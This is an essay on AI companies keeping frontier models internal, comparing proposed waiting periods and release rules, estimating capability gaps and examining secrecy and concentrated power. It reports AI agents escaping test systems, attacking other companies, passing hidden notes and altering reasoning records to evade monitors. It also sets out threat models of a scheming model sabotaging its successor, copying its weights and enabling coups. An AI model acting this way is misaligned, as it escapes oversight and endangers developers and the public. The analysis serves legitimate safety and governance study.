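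Part of the safety work has to come before the closed period, because a company that waits until training is over to decide how to contain its model may already have lost control of it. METR recommended in 2025 that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test earlier for dangerous capabilities, and strengthen security throughout development.

### Turning the wait into a rule

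A company that keeps a model closed can still spend the time building a stronger one, which waiting periods are meant to prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven AI research, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing development as "infeasible and undesirable".

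Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and said it might extend the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the shorter period to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. A company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals that don't, which is a good reason to want a law.

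Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had suggested a stricter rule on 11 November. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. Wang presents this as one form of an idea from the AI Futures Project, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research.

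The table compares these proposals with Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run.

| Measure | What it blocks | When the clock starts | What it leaves alone | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal wait: 60–90 days at first | Use of a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | After training | Safety research, other internal work and sales | Describe capability research as safety research, or make many small upgrades |
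| Anthropic's own wait: 14 days | Research to improve future models with any model that "advances the frontier" | After training | The same activities, and all research with older models | Use the same methods, or abandon the promise |
| Anthropic's training delay: at least six weeks | Pre-training of its next generation of models | November 2026, the original start date | Existing models and research on better training methods | Use the time to improve the recipe, then train a stronger model |
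| Wang's wait: 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | When the auditor receives the hash | Further training, models below a capability floor, and approved emergencies | Stretch the meaning of "safety testing", or secretly run an unfiled version |
| AI Futures Project's lag: nine months | Any part in AI research | When the model was trained | Other work, and research with older models | Disguise research as other work, or dispute the training date of a model that keeps changing |

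A wait that begins "after training" is ambiguous if staff use early versions of a model, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. Wang's rule avoids this by setting a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. A developer could still file a new checkpoint every day and always use the newest one that had completed its wait. The company's working model would then stay a fixed number of days behind its best one, but work would never have to stop.

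Wang allows training to continue during the wait for two reasons. If the rule blocked training, developers would have an incentive to select fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods, and might later apply them all at once, producing a sudden jump in ability.

Developers could also use small upgrades to get around a rule that covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Wang compares each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually add up to a covered model. A developer that wrongly said its model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

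Wang's broad ban would be easier to check than Amodei's narrower one, because an inspector would not have to decide whether an experiment was meant to improve capabilities or safety. But someone would still need to see which models were running and what they were doing, which is one reason Amodei also wants embedded evaluators. (Some would replace the fixed wait with a release condition. Patel has proposed one, and Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research.)

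These waiting periods would not necessarily have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped during testing, which every proposal permits. A waiting period therefore also needs secure test systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident either, because it happened much earlier in development.

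### How much time the waits would buy

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the effect of making each new model wait before use, with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay from each wait. But the delays accumulate because the wait applies to one model after another.

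Lifland reports related estimates from the same project for two earlier milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

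Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The two analyses support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions. For the longer wait, Lifland's group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Even so, the results are far below the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, putting off superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months, which makes the nine-month lag look less extreme.

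In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". He was measuring the delay against his competitors, and six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead but very little time for alignment research.

Taking the lead may also leave everyone less time for safety work. Amodei believes Anthropic can improve the industry through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is a bad tradeoff, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and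 thinks a company can set an example from second place. A long closed period would also weaken Amodei's strategy, because competitors can't copy safety practices they don't know about.

### Was the time well spent?

Anthropic recently delayed both training and release to make time for safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed pre-training from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical employees who had worked on making models more capable had recently switched to alignment, security or safeguards, and over 100 more, including several senior leaders of capability work, were now doing the same. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced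 AI models to improve safety*, describes as a way to let safety measures catch up with development. The pause would last until the company had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

These changes are costly, so they are better evidence of intent than a promise would be. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. The fixes suggest that the time was useful, but also that Anthropic had been keeping powerful unreleased models on systems with thousands of unfixed security issues.

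Staff numbers and repairs measure effort. To show results, a company could publish its conditions for ending the closed period before the period begins. Outsiders could then attack the model's safeguards and the company's network at the start and again at the end, with equal time and resources, and report how often they succeeded. Anthropic has promised to extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but nobody outside the company can check whether it is satisfied.

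Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. An evaluator can test the claim that no model can copy its own weights out of a particular network, but the claim that a model is "well aligned" is too vague to test. A developer should also report how much more capable its models became during the closed period and how it divided its computing power between safety and capability work. If its safeguards hardly improved while a much stronger successor neared completion, it used the time mainly to get further ahead.

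Good test results may still mislead if a model can tell that it is being watched. Observing the model at ordinary work can reduce this problem, but Wang's rule would forbid such work until the waiting period ended. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that internal use may help a company assess alignment, and suggests starting in lower-stakes settings than AI research. A waiting period could allow a limited trial in which the model does routine office tasks, for example, and has no access to the code that trains its successor.

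## Using an unreleased model to build its successor

Building the next model has wider consequences than anything else a company can do with an unreleased one. A chatbot's bad advice harms the customer, and the developer can correct the model, but if a model makes a mistake while training its successor, or sabotages the work, the fault may end up in a more capable system, which then helps to build the one after that. Amodei's waiting period would make a company wait a few months before using a model this way, but the company could still start while the public had no access to the model. Some critics think a company should release a model to the public before using it to build the next one.

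### Why a test before release comes too late

In January 2025, many companies' safety policies focused on testing a model before its release. METR argued that this approach suits products such as cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before anyone outside the company has access to it.

Theft is one way this could happen. Employees might also misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubted that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. The model itself might also pursue aims its developers never intended. METR feared that such a model, working as an agent inside the company, could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or gain human helpers through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training,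 before there is a finished model to test.

A safeguard against one of these dangers may do little about the others. Strong protection for the weights keeps out a thief but not an employee authorized to use the model. Rules about which employees may use it don't restrain an agent the company has already set to work.

METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid building models that their precautions couldn't handle. It still considered tests before release necessary, because they can prevent harm by outside users. It also granted that keeping a model's existence secret provides some protection. But secrecy protects only against outsiders, and two of the three dangers METR identified come from inside the company.

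### How a company could lose control without noticing

Stix and colleagues described in April 2025 how a misaligned model might exploit its position inside a company. They were most concerned about a "scheming" model, which covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. A company builds a model that can do much of the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable employees. The company furthest ahead gains the most from automating this work, so it has a reason to keep the model to itself.
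2. Staff give the model privileges that customers would not get, such as access to the company's research systems. It may also have fewer safeguards than a public version.
3. The model is scheming, but the company doesn't know this. It puts the model to work on AI research, perhaps even in place of some safety researchers.
4. The model uses this work to gain access to more resources, and nobody detects or stops it.
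5. The company eventually loses control of the model, and perhaps of successors that the model helped to build.

The third step matters most. If the model shares its developers' aims, the other steps describe very productive research. If it doesn't, the company has given it access to the systems that could reveal that its aims differ. The model might even be writing the security team's software, which would make sabotage easier for it than for a human who has to get past that team.

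In 2025 Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether companies ran internal models with incomplete safeguards, but there is some now. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan also thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not name one (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

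OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it applies to public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests. A developer can have a good reason to remove safeguards in a test, since this shows what the model could do without them. But the test system then has to contain the model, and in these cases it did not.

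Monitoring has also failed when companies used it. According to Gioino, OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had not flagged what the agents were doing, and the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Sam Manning, also of GovAI, said the agents had tried to hide their actions and alter the records of their reasoning. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research later found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents until 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

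These incidents support the second and fourth steps of the scenario better than the third. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, not carrying out a long-term plan to corrupt a successor. AI also can't yet do the research alone. METR found in the autumn of 2026 that models at Anthropic could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers there saw "signs of life". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

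### Who would check the model?

In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo objected to secret development because so few people would be in a position to notice that something was wrong. He expected a company that built AGI to hide it for some months while using it to automate research. During that time, a few dozen people would have to determine whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

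The system's good behavior so far might be a pretense. Retraining it in a form that humans could monitor might make it safer, but would take time and money and leave the company with a weaker model. People who have already approved a risky plan and believe a rival is close behind have a strong incentive to conclude that the system is safe.

Kokotajlo distinguishes alignment failures that a system tries to hide from those it does not. Developers can usually correct an unhidden failure when they find it, but a single hidden one could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its overseers and has broad access to the company's computers. He compares this with rocketry, where rockets still blow up even though engineers have well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what aims a system will acquire in training.

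A hidden fault may be more likely to be found if more people review the model. If each reviewer independently had a 1% chance of spotting it, 30 reviewers would find it about 26% of the time, and 300 would find it 95% of the time. Real reviewers are less independent, because people who share an employer and a set of tests tend to miss the same things. This is a reason to include outsiders, and not just to enlarge the internal team.

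Kokotajlo suggested that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they are still using internally. The companies would also publish their internal test scores and a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the system is acceptably safe, and let employees criticise it in public. He thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought people tend to exaggerate that drawback.

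So far Kokotajlo's forecast of a tiny, isolated group does not fit Anthropic well. When METR plotted the company's internal models, it dated each one by when most employees could use it, so these models were not confined to a few teams. Anthropic has also moved more than a hundred technical staff into safety and security work. But employees who use a model at work are not necessarily looking for signs that it is deceptive, and Kokotajlo expected companies to restrict access more tightly as their models became more valuable. His argument about outsiders still holds, because nobody outside Anthropic could study those models until the company gave them access.

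### How far ahead are the internal models?

All these dangers grow with the gap between what a company has and what the public can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best public evidence on this, although Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative. METR compared public and internal models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

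Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes some of the company's own tests, so its scores are not comparable with those on the public index. Anthropic rates its best public model, Fable 5.2, at 179.4, while Epoch AI, the research group that runs the public index, rates it at about 173. Subtracting the public score from Anthropic's would give a gap of about six points that has nothing to do with secrecy.

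Brinton calculated from METR's chart that Anthropic's best internal score exceeded its best public score by a daily average of about 5 points between late February and late September 2026. Staff received an early version of Mythos Preview at the start of that period, and the best internal model at the end was one labelled "Model 4". The average rises to 5.4 points if the calculation allows for the weeks when a government order had taken Fable 5 off the market.

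The table converts points into months using two rates of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, reports Anthropic's estimate that its models' scores rose by 15.5 points a year until Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards. The second row uses the gap that Seth Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on 4 December, between Fable 5.2 and a new internal model that scored 186.3.

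| Gap in AECI points | Time to close it at 15.5 points a year | Time to close it at 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (average, February to September) | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 6.9 (early December) | 5.3 months | 2.9 months |

At the recent pace, the public was on average about two months behind, and it is now nearly three. Lifland notes that the latest gap is about as large as the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so Anthropic's staff have roughly one extra upgrade. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that three to nine months typically passed between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement. Anthropic's recent delays are at or below the short end of that range.

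Brinton's average starts on the day an unusually strong internal model arrived, and a longer period might have produced a smaller figure. But it also excludes any time when only a small team could use a model, which makes the true gap larger. An average also hides the largest gaps. In a graph in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview scores around 161 and Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scores around 153.

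Researchers also lack comparable figures for other companies. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart that included an unreleased model from that month, but it shows a measure of training rather than what the model can do. Kaplan then published similar data for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The data revealed three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

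### Why the same delay can hide a growing gap

The capability gap between a company and the public is the release delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If the public is always three months behind, a company that improves by 15.5 points a year has an internal lead of 3.9 points. At 28.8 points a year, the same delay produces a lead of 7.2 points, and if the pace doubled again, the lead would be 14.4. A company could therefore truthfully say it was releasing models as promptly as ever while the public fell further behind.

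Progress does seem to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on AECI scores, which grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

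METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Many of the tests are also now too easy to show differences between the best models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the speed has doubled and the effects of the different causes are additive, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without it. METR was very unsure of this share, but confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. If METR is right about AI's role, the internal models are already helping to widen the gap between them and the public ones.

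The gap may widen in the coming months because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its misuse classifiers. If its internal models keep gaining 2.4 points a month, a three-month pause would add about 7 points to the gap. Anthropic has also delayed its next training run, which should reduce this increase somewhat.

But scores don't show how a company uses an internal model. Anthropic could have a model 7 points ahead of public models and use it only for safety tests, or one 2 points ahead that writes most of the code for its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger Stix and colleagues described.

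### Patel's 90-day rule

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period but wants it to depend on public use, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

The dates for Mythos show how much difference this would make. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. If Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days had started when staff began using Mythos, it would have ended between 25 April and 25 May. Patel's wait would have ended on 7 September at the earliest, because he would not let a company use Mythos for AI research until Fable had been public for at least 90 days.

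Companies would not have to release every model they train. Patel wants them to take as long as they need to make a model honest and to build safeguards against its use for weapons and cyberattacks. The public version might also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it that way while its American developer waited.

Without such a rule, he expects the gap to grow because release is becoming less worthwhile for the leading company. A public model needs classifiers, interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers and legal work. It also needs training in skills that contribute nothing to AI research, such as making slides. This work slows the company down, and its leaders may expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

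*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the figures that Patel offers as evidence, which come from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimated that Anthropic accounted for about a third of the world's use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. More than 70% of Anthropic's computing power reportedly went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, and a growing internal share doesn't mean sales are shrinking. Anthropic also has new shareholders who expect revenue. Still, the figures suggest that a company could come to see its customers as a smaller part of its business.

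### Are the safety problems the same?

Patel's case depends on the claim that the problems a company must solve before it can safely release a model are "a subset of the ones you have to solve anyway" before the model builds its successor. If so, a model that is too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for AI research. He compares a company that disagrees to someone who decides a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby.

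Taken literally, the claim is false. Releasing a model and using it for internal research each require a company to solve several problems that matter much less for the other.

| Problem | Before public release | Before AI-driven AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Essential | Less important, because users are few and known |
| Rivals collect answers to copy the model | Important | Hardly arises |
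| The model gives laypeople bad medical or legal advice | Important | Hardly arises |
| The model takes harmful actions that nobody requested | Essential | Essential |
| The model hides its reasoning from monitors | Important | Essential |
| The model corrupts its successor's training | Little opportunity | Essential |

A model that does exactly what its user wants would be safe among honest researchers, but it might help a terrorist if it were sold to everyone. Developers add classifiers and train models to refuse certain requests because some members of the public are malicious. A determined attacker can also try thousands of prompts and needs only one to work. When only its staff use the model, a company can vet them and keep records of what they ask.

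Patel answers that a company that can't catch such misuse can't catch a rogue model either. If its monitors miss a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he would not trust them to notice a swarm of agents poisoning training data or leaving hidden weaknesses in the test systems that will hold the next model. He considers this internal failure strictly worse, because the successor could do everything the current model can, and more.

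This is a good reply for failures of monitoring, where the two jobs overlap. But screening for questions about pathogens is different from checking thousands of lines of code for sabotage, and a company might be good at one and poor at the other. Patel's argument is also weaker for a model that is unusually capable in biology but mediocre at AI research, because releasing it to the public might be more dangerous than using it in the laboratory.

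METR pointed out that staff are not perfectly trustworthy either, so a company still needs some protection against malicious users when it uses a model internally. It needs less than it would with outside users, and can rely more on vetting and restricted accounts.

AdamYedidia restates the argument without assuming that the problems are the same. Releasing a powerful model is risky, but using it for recursive self-improvement is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first. If it isn't satisfied that the smaller risk is acceptable, it should not take the larger one. This version is more persuasive than the subset claim, but it also depends on the model. Self-improvement is the larger risk, as Patel describes, when the model can do much of the work of AI research and has good safeguards against misuse. Release may be riskier if the main danger is what strangers could do with the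 model.

AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, doubted that 90 days of public use without incident would show much about whether a model was safe for AI research. Customers don't ask a chatbot to train its successor, and a scheming model would have good reason to behave well while they were watching. The internal version may also differ from the public one. Under Patel's rule, millions of people could test Fable and its classifiers, and the company could then use Mythos internally with fewer safeguards. A public trial would reveal more if the company had to use the same safeguards internally, apart from those that block legitimate research.

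### Objections to forced release

Patel's rule would give more people access to dangerous abilities. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that later safety improvements may not undo the spread of capabilities already released. Someone in 2035 might easily get past the safeguards of a 2026 model, and its knowledge of biology could be just as deadly then. However, Mcmurchie is thinking mainly of open models. Patel's rule would not require anyone to publish weights, and a developer that hosts its own model can improve the safeguards later or switch the model off. The remaining danger is in the first months after release, when attackers may find a way past the safeguards before the developer does.

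Forced release could also help rivals, who could distil a public model even if it refuses to do AI research. Brinton, who favours a similar rule, thinks the United States could still keep its lead over China and that companies would not lose much revenue, but doesn't expect the rule to slow development enough by itself.

A less obvious drawback of Patel's rule is the pressure to release models too early. Every week a company spent improving its safeguards would delay its next model by a week. A company in a close race would be tempted to release a model as soon as it could defend the decision, and Mills reports that employees at the leading companies already fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Current practice has a similar weakness, since a company can use a model internally before its safeguards are ready, but this does not also expose the public to the model's misuse.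 Patel's rule would be safer if an independent evaluator had to approve the safeguards before the 90 days began.

It would also make a company's research depend on events that have little to do with safety, such as the order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) draws the lesson for American developers that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning. If a suspension stopped Patel's clock, an official who blocked a product would also block its successor. Some people would welcome that power, but legislators should decide deliberately whether to grant it.

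A company might respond by releasing the model in name only, at a very high price or with most of its abilities disabled. The rule would therefore have to define how many people must have access and how closely the public version must resemble the internal one.

Mills suggests that developers who prefer to keep their most capable models internal might still offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. The small group Kokotajlo describes would then be responsible for checking the model.

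Kokotajlo's own proposal avoids more of these drawbacks than either alternative. Ten thousand researchers with monitored accounts could look for deception in a model before it did any AI research, and the company could vet them first. They would include far fewer malicious people than the general public, though they would also try fewer things. A law could require this kind of access first and public release later, once the safeguards against unvetted users are ready.

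Pachocki has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. This condition does not involve access, and it ties the next step directly to oversight. The subset argument relies on public release for the same purpose. But Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model considerably better at AI research.

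## Secret capability, concentrated power and public consent

Even if a company's secret model did exactly what its owners wanted, removing the risk of a loss of control, the project would still face a political objection. People exposed to a large danger, or who stand to lose much of their power to someone else, have a claim to know about it and to influence what happens. If they don't know, they can't prepare, protest, sue or vote for someone who would stop it. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) makes the similar point that citizens can neither consent to nor dissent from what government officials hide from them.

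### How a few people could gain unchecked power

The argument about power starts with a company that has built AI able to do most intellectual work and has told almost nobody. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo suggests that the company's leaders would fear a public backlash and privately worry that someone might shut them down. He expects them to tell the White House even if their intentions are bad, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it. A president who already knew about it, and had heard that the technology must be kept from China, would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

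This small group would make decisions that affect everyone, such as whether the AI may help win a war, identify employees who leak, or defeat the company's critics in a publicity campaign. It would also have to decide whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. That is close to a constitutional question, and the group could settle it when writing the model's instructions.

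Outsiders might not notice how far the group had got. Until now they could follow AI progress partly through new products and hardware purchases, but Stix and colleagues point out that software improvements need neither. In their example, algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so each year the same performance needs a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raised this to ninefold, which is two successive threefold improvements, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months with the same buildings and chips.

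Anyone who wants to seize power has usually needed many other people to cooperate. When senior Soviet officials attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen:

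- An institution's leader could deploy AI that obeys the leader even when an order is illegal.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that other people, such as an army, then adopt.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Closed-door development makes the last two easier. Outsiders can't search for a hidden loyalty in a model they can't examine, and they won't demand a share of an ability they haven't heard of. In early 2025, users found a much cruder kind of favouritism in Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because they could question the model. If the model had been internal, only xAI's staff could have found it.

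Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to make decisions faster than regulators can investigate them, and workers would have less leverage over a company whose AI workforce can't strike. Elections also depend on information, because voters and rival candidates can't judge a government's performance without the facts, as the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*.

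Power can shift without anyone planning a coup. Stix and colleagues describe a government that gradually comes to rely on a company's AI for strategic operations, until the company has influence that no voter gave it. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who worry that they will go on trial for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it. He used to think the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power.

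This argument is about future systems, and several of its conditions don't hold yet. AI can't do the most important research by itself, most of Anthropic's employees can use its internal models, and OpenAI soon matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability. A coup would also require control of armed force, which depends on how far armies come to rely on AI. The danger would grow if one company's lead lengthened and fewer of its staff knew what its models could do.

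Publicity alone wouldn't prevent this outcome, since people can watch a company become too powerful and still fail to stop it. It mainly gives other institutions time to act. Publishing the weights would be a poor remedy because it would give other would-be plotters the same abilities. Davidson and his colleagues prefer to give several accountable institutions access, so that no small group has the strongest AI to itself.

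### Could the secret survive being explained?

The political objection to secrecy needs a way to distinguish legitimate secrets from illegitimate ones. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that if a plan can succeed only in secret because everyone would oppose it, they would oppose it because it threatens them with injustice. Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005).

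Kant's test allows some secrets because it applies to the principle behind an action, not to every detail. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can publicly defend the practice of surprise raids. An AI company could likewise defend a principle of withholding instructions for making a pathogen, but it could hardly defend hiding its best model to keep legislators from stopping the company.

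The test has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, a company can make almost any principle acceptable by stating it vaguely, for example "We keep secret whatever responsible development requires." Second, Kant judged some of his examples by whether publicity would defeat the plan, and he accepted that a ruler with irresistible power can announce a principle without that risk. By this standard, a company that nobody could stop would pass more easily than a weak one. To repair the test, the philosopher David Luban suggested treating defeat by publicity as evidence of injustice only when people would have morally good reasons to resist the plan, and the encyclopedia endorses this change.

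The British philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended the opposite view in 1874. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their effect on total happiness, and he thought an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done in secret. He added that this doctrine should stay fairly secret, because most people would misapply it. An AI executive who thinks that only the company can handle superintelligence, and that the public would panic if it knew, reasons much as Sidgwick did. The executive might be right, but a reckless or power-hungry one could make the same argument, and the public would have no way to tell them apart.

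The American philosopher John Rawls's idea of "public reason" requires the reasons for political power to be ones that free and equal citizens can all reasonably be expected to accept. One argument for this requirement is that people have an interest in understanding and endorsing the rules that constrain them. Preventing a man-made epidemic meets the requirement, but a founder's private vision of how AI should remake society does not, however sincere it is.

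### Deciding in public what to keep secret

A policy can pass Kant's test in a thought experiment, without anyone consulting the real public. Two later writers paid more attention to who keeps a secret and who allows it.

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defined secrecy as intentional concealment and did not presume that it is wrong. People need some control over what others know to protect their plans, property and private lives. But she thought this defence weakens when the people keeping the secret have power over others, who then deserve a justification. She also warned that secrecy can damage the judgement of the people who keep secrets, because it shields them from criticism. Her warning applies to a few dozen people deciding in isolation whether a superhuman AI is trustworthy.

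Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) addresses a dilemma: democracy requires publicity, but some democratic policies fail if the public knows their details. His solution is to be open about the decision to keep a secret, which he calls "second-order publicity". For instance, a town council can publicly debate and approve the use of unmarked police cars without telling drivers where the cars will be. Citizens still know that this information is being withheld and can change the policy.

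Officials often defend a secret as necessary. Mokrosinska argues that necessity can't make secrecy democratically legitimate, although it may sometimes justify an act that officials had no democratic authority to perform. People often disagree about whether an emergency exists and how much secrecy it requires, and the secrecy prevents them from debating either question. Her example is the mass surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, which relied on disputed judgements about security and privacy. Claims of necessity also tend to spread to new areas. A 1991 American law explicitly connects national security to the country's economic well-being, and a government could easily extend that reasoning to a company's commercial lead in AI.

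Together, these arguments suggest five conditions for a legitimate closed period:

- **Authorised rules.** An accountable body, normally a legislature, has decided in public what a developer may conceal, from whom and for what reasons.
- **Known existence.** The public knows that the project exists and roughly what its AI can do.
- **Limited duration.** Secrecy ends at a date or event set in advance, unless an accountable body renews it.
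- **Review.** People who are independent of the project can see what it conceals and can end the secrecy if the reasons no longer apply.
- **Later disclosure.** The record becomes public while people can still hold the decision-makers responsible.

The condition that a secret's existence be known is the most open to challenge. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a "Glomar response". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this defensible if the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusing and procedural checks exist. Such a refusal might be justified for a single file whose existence would identify a spy. It is much harder to justify for an AI project that could change who governs, because the public could not debate the most important thing about it.

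### The Manhattan Project and two AI projects

President Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb project in secret, and officials hid most of its roughly $2 billion cost in general military budgets. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into war spending, began asking about one of the project's plants. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. A few congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president.

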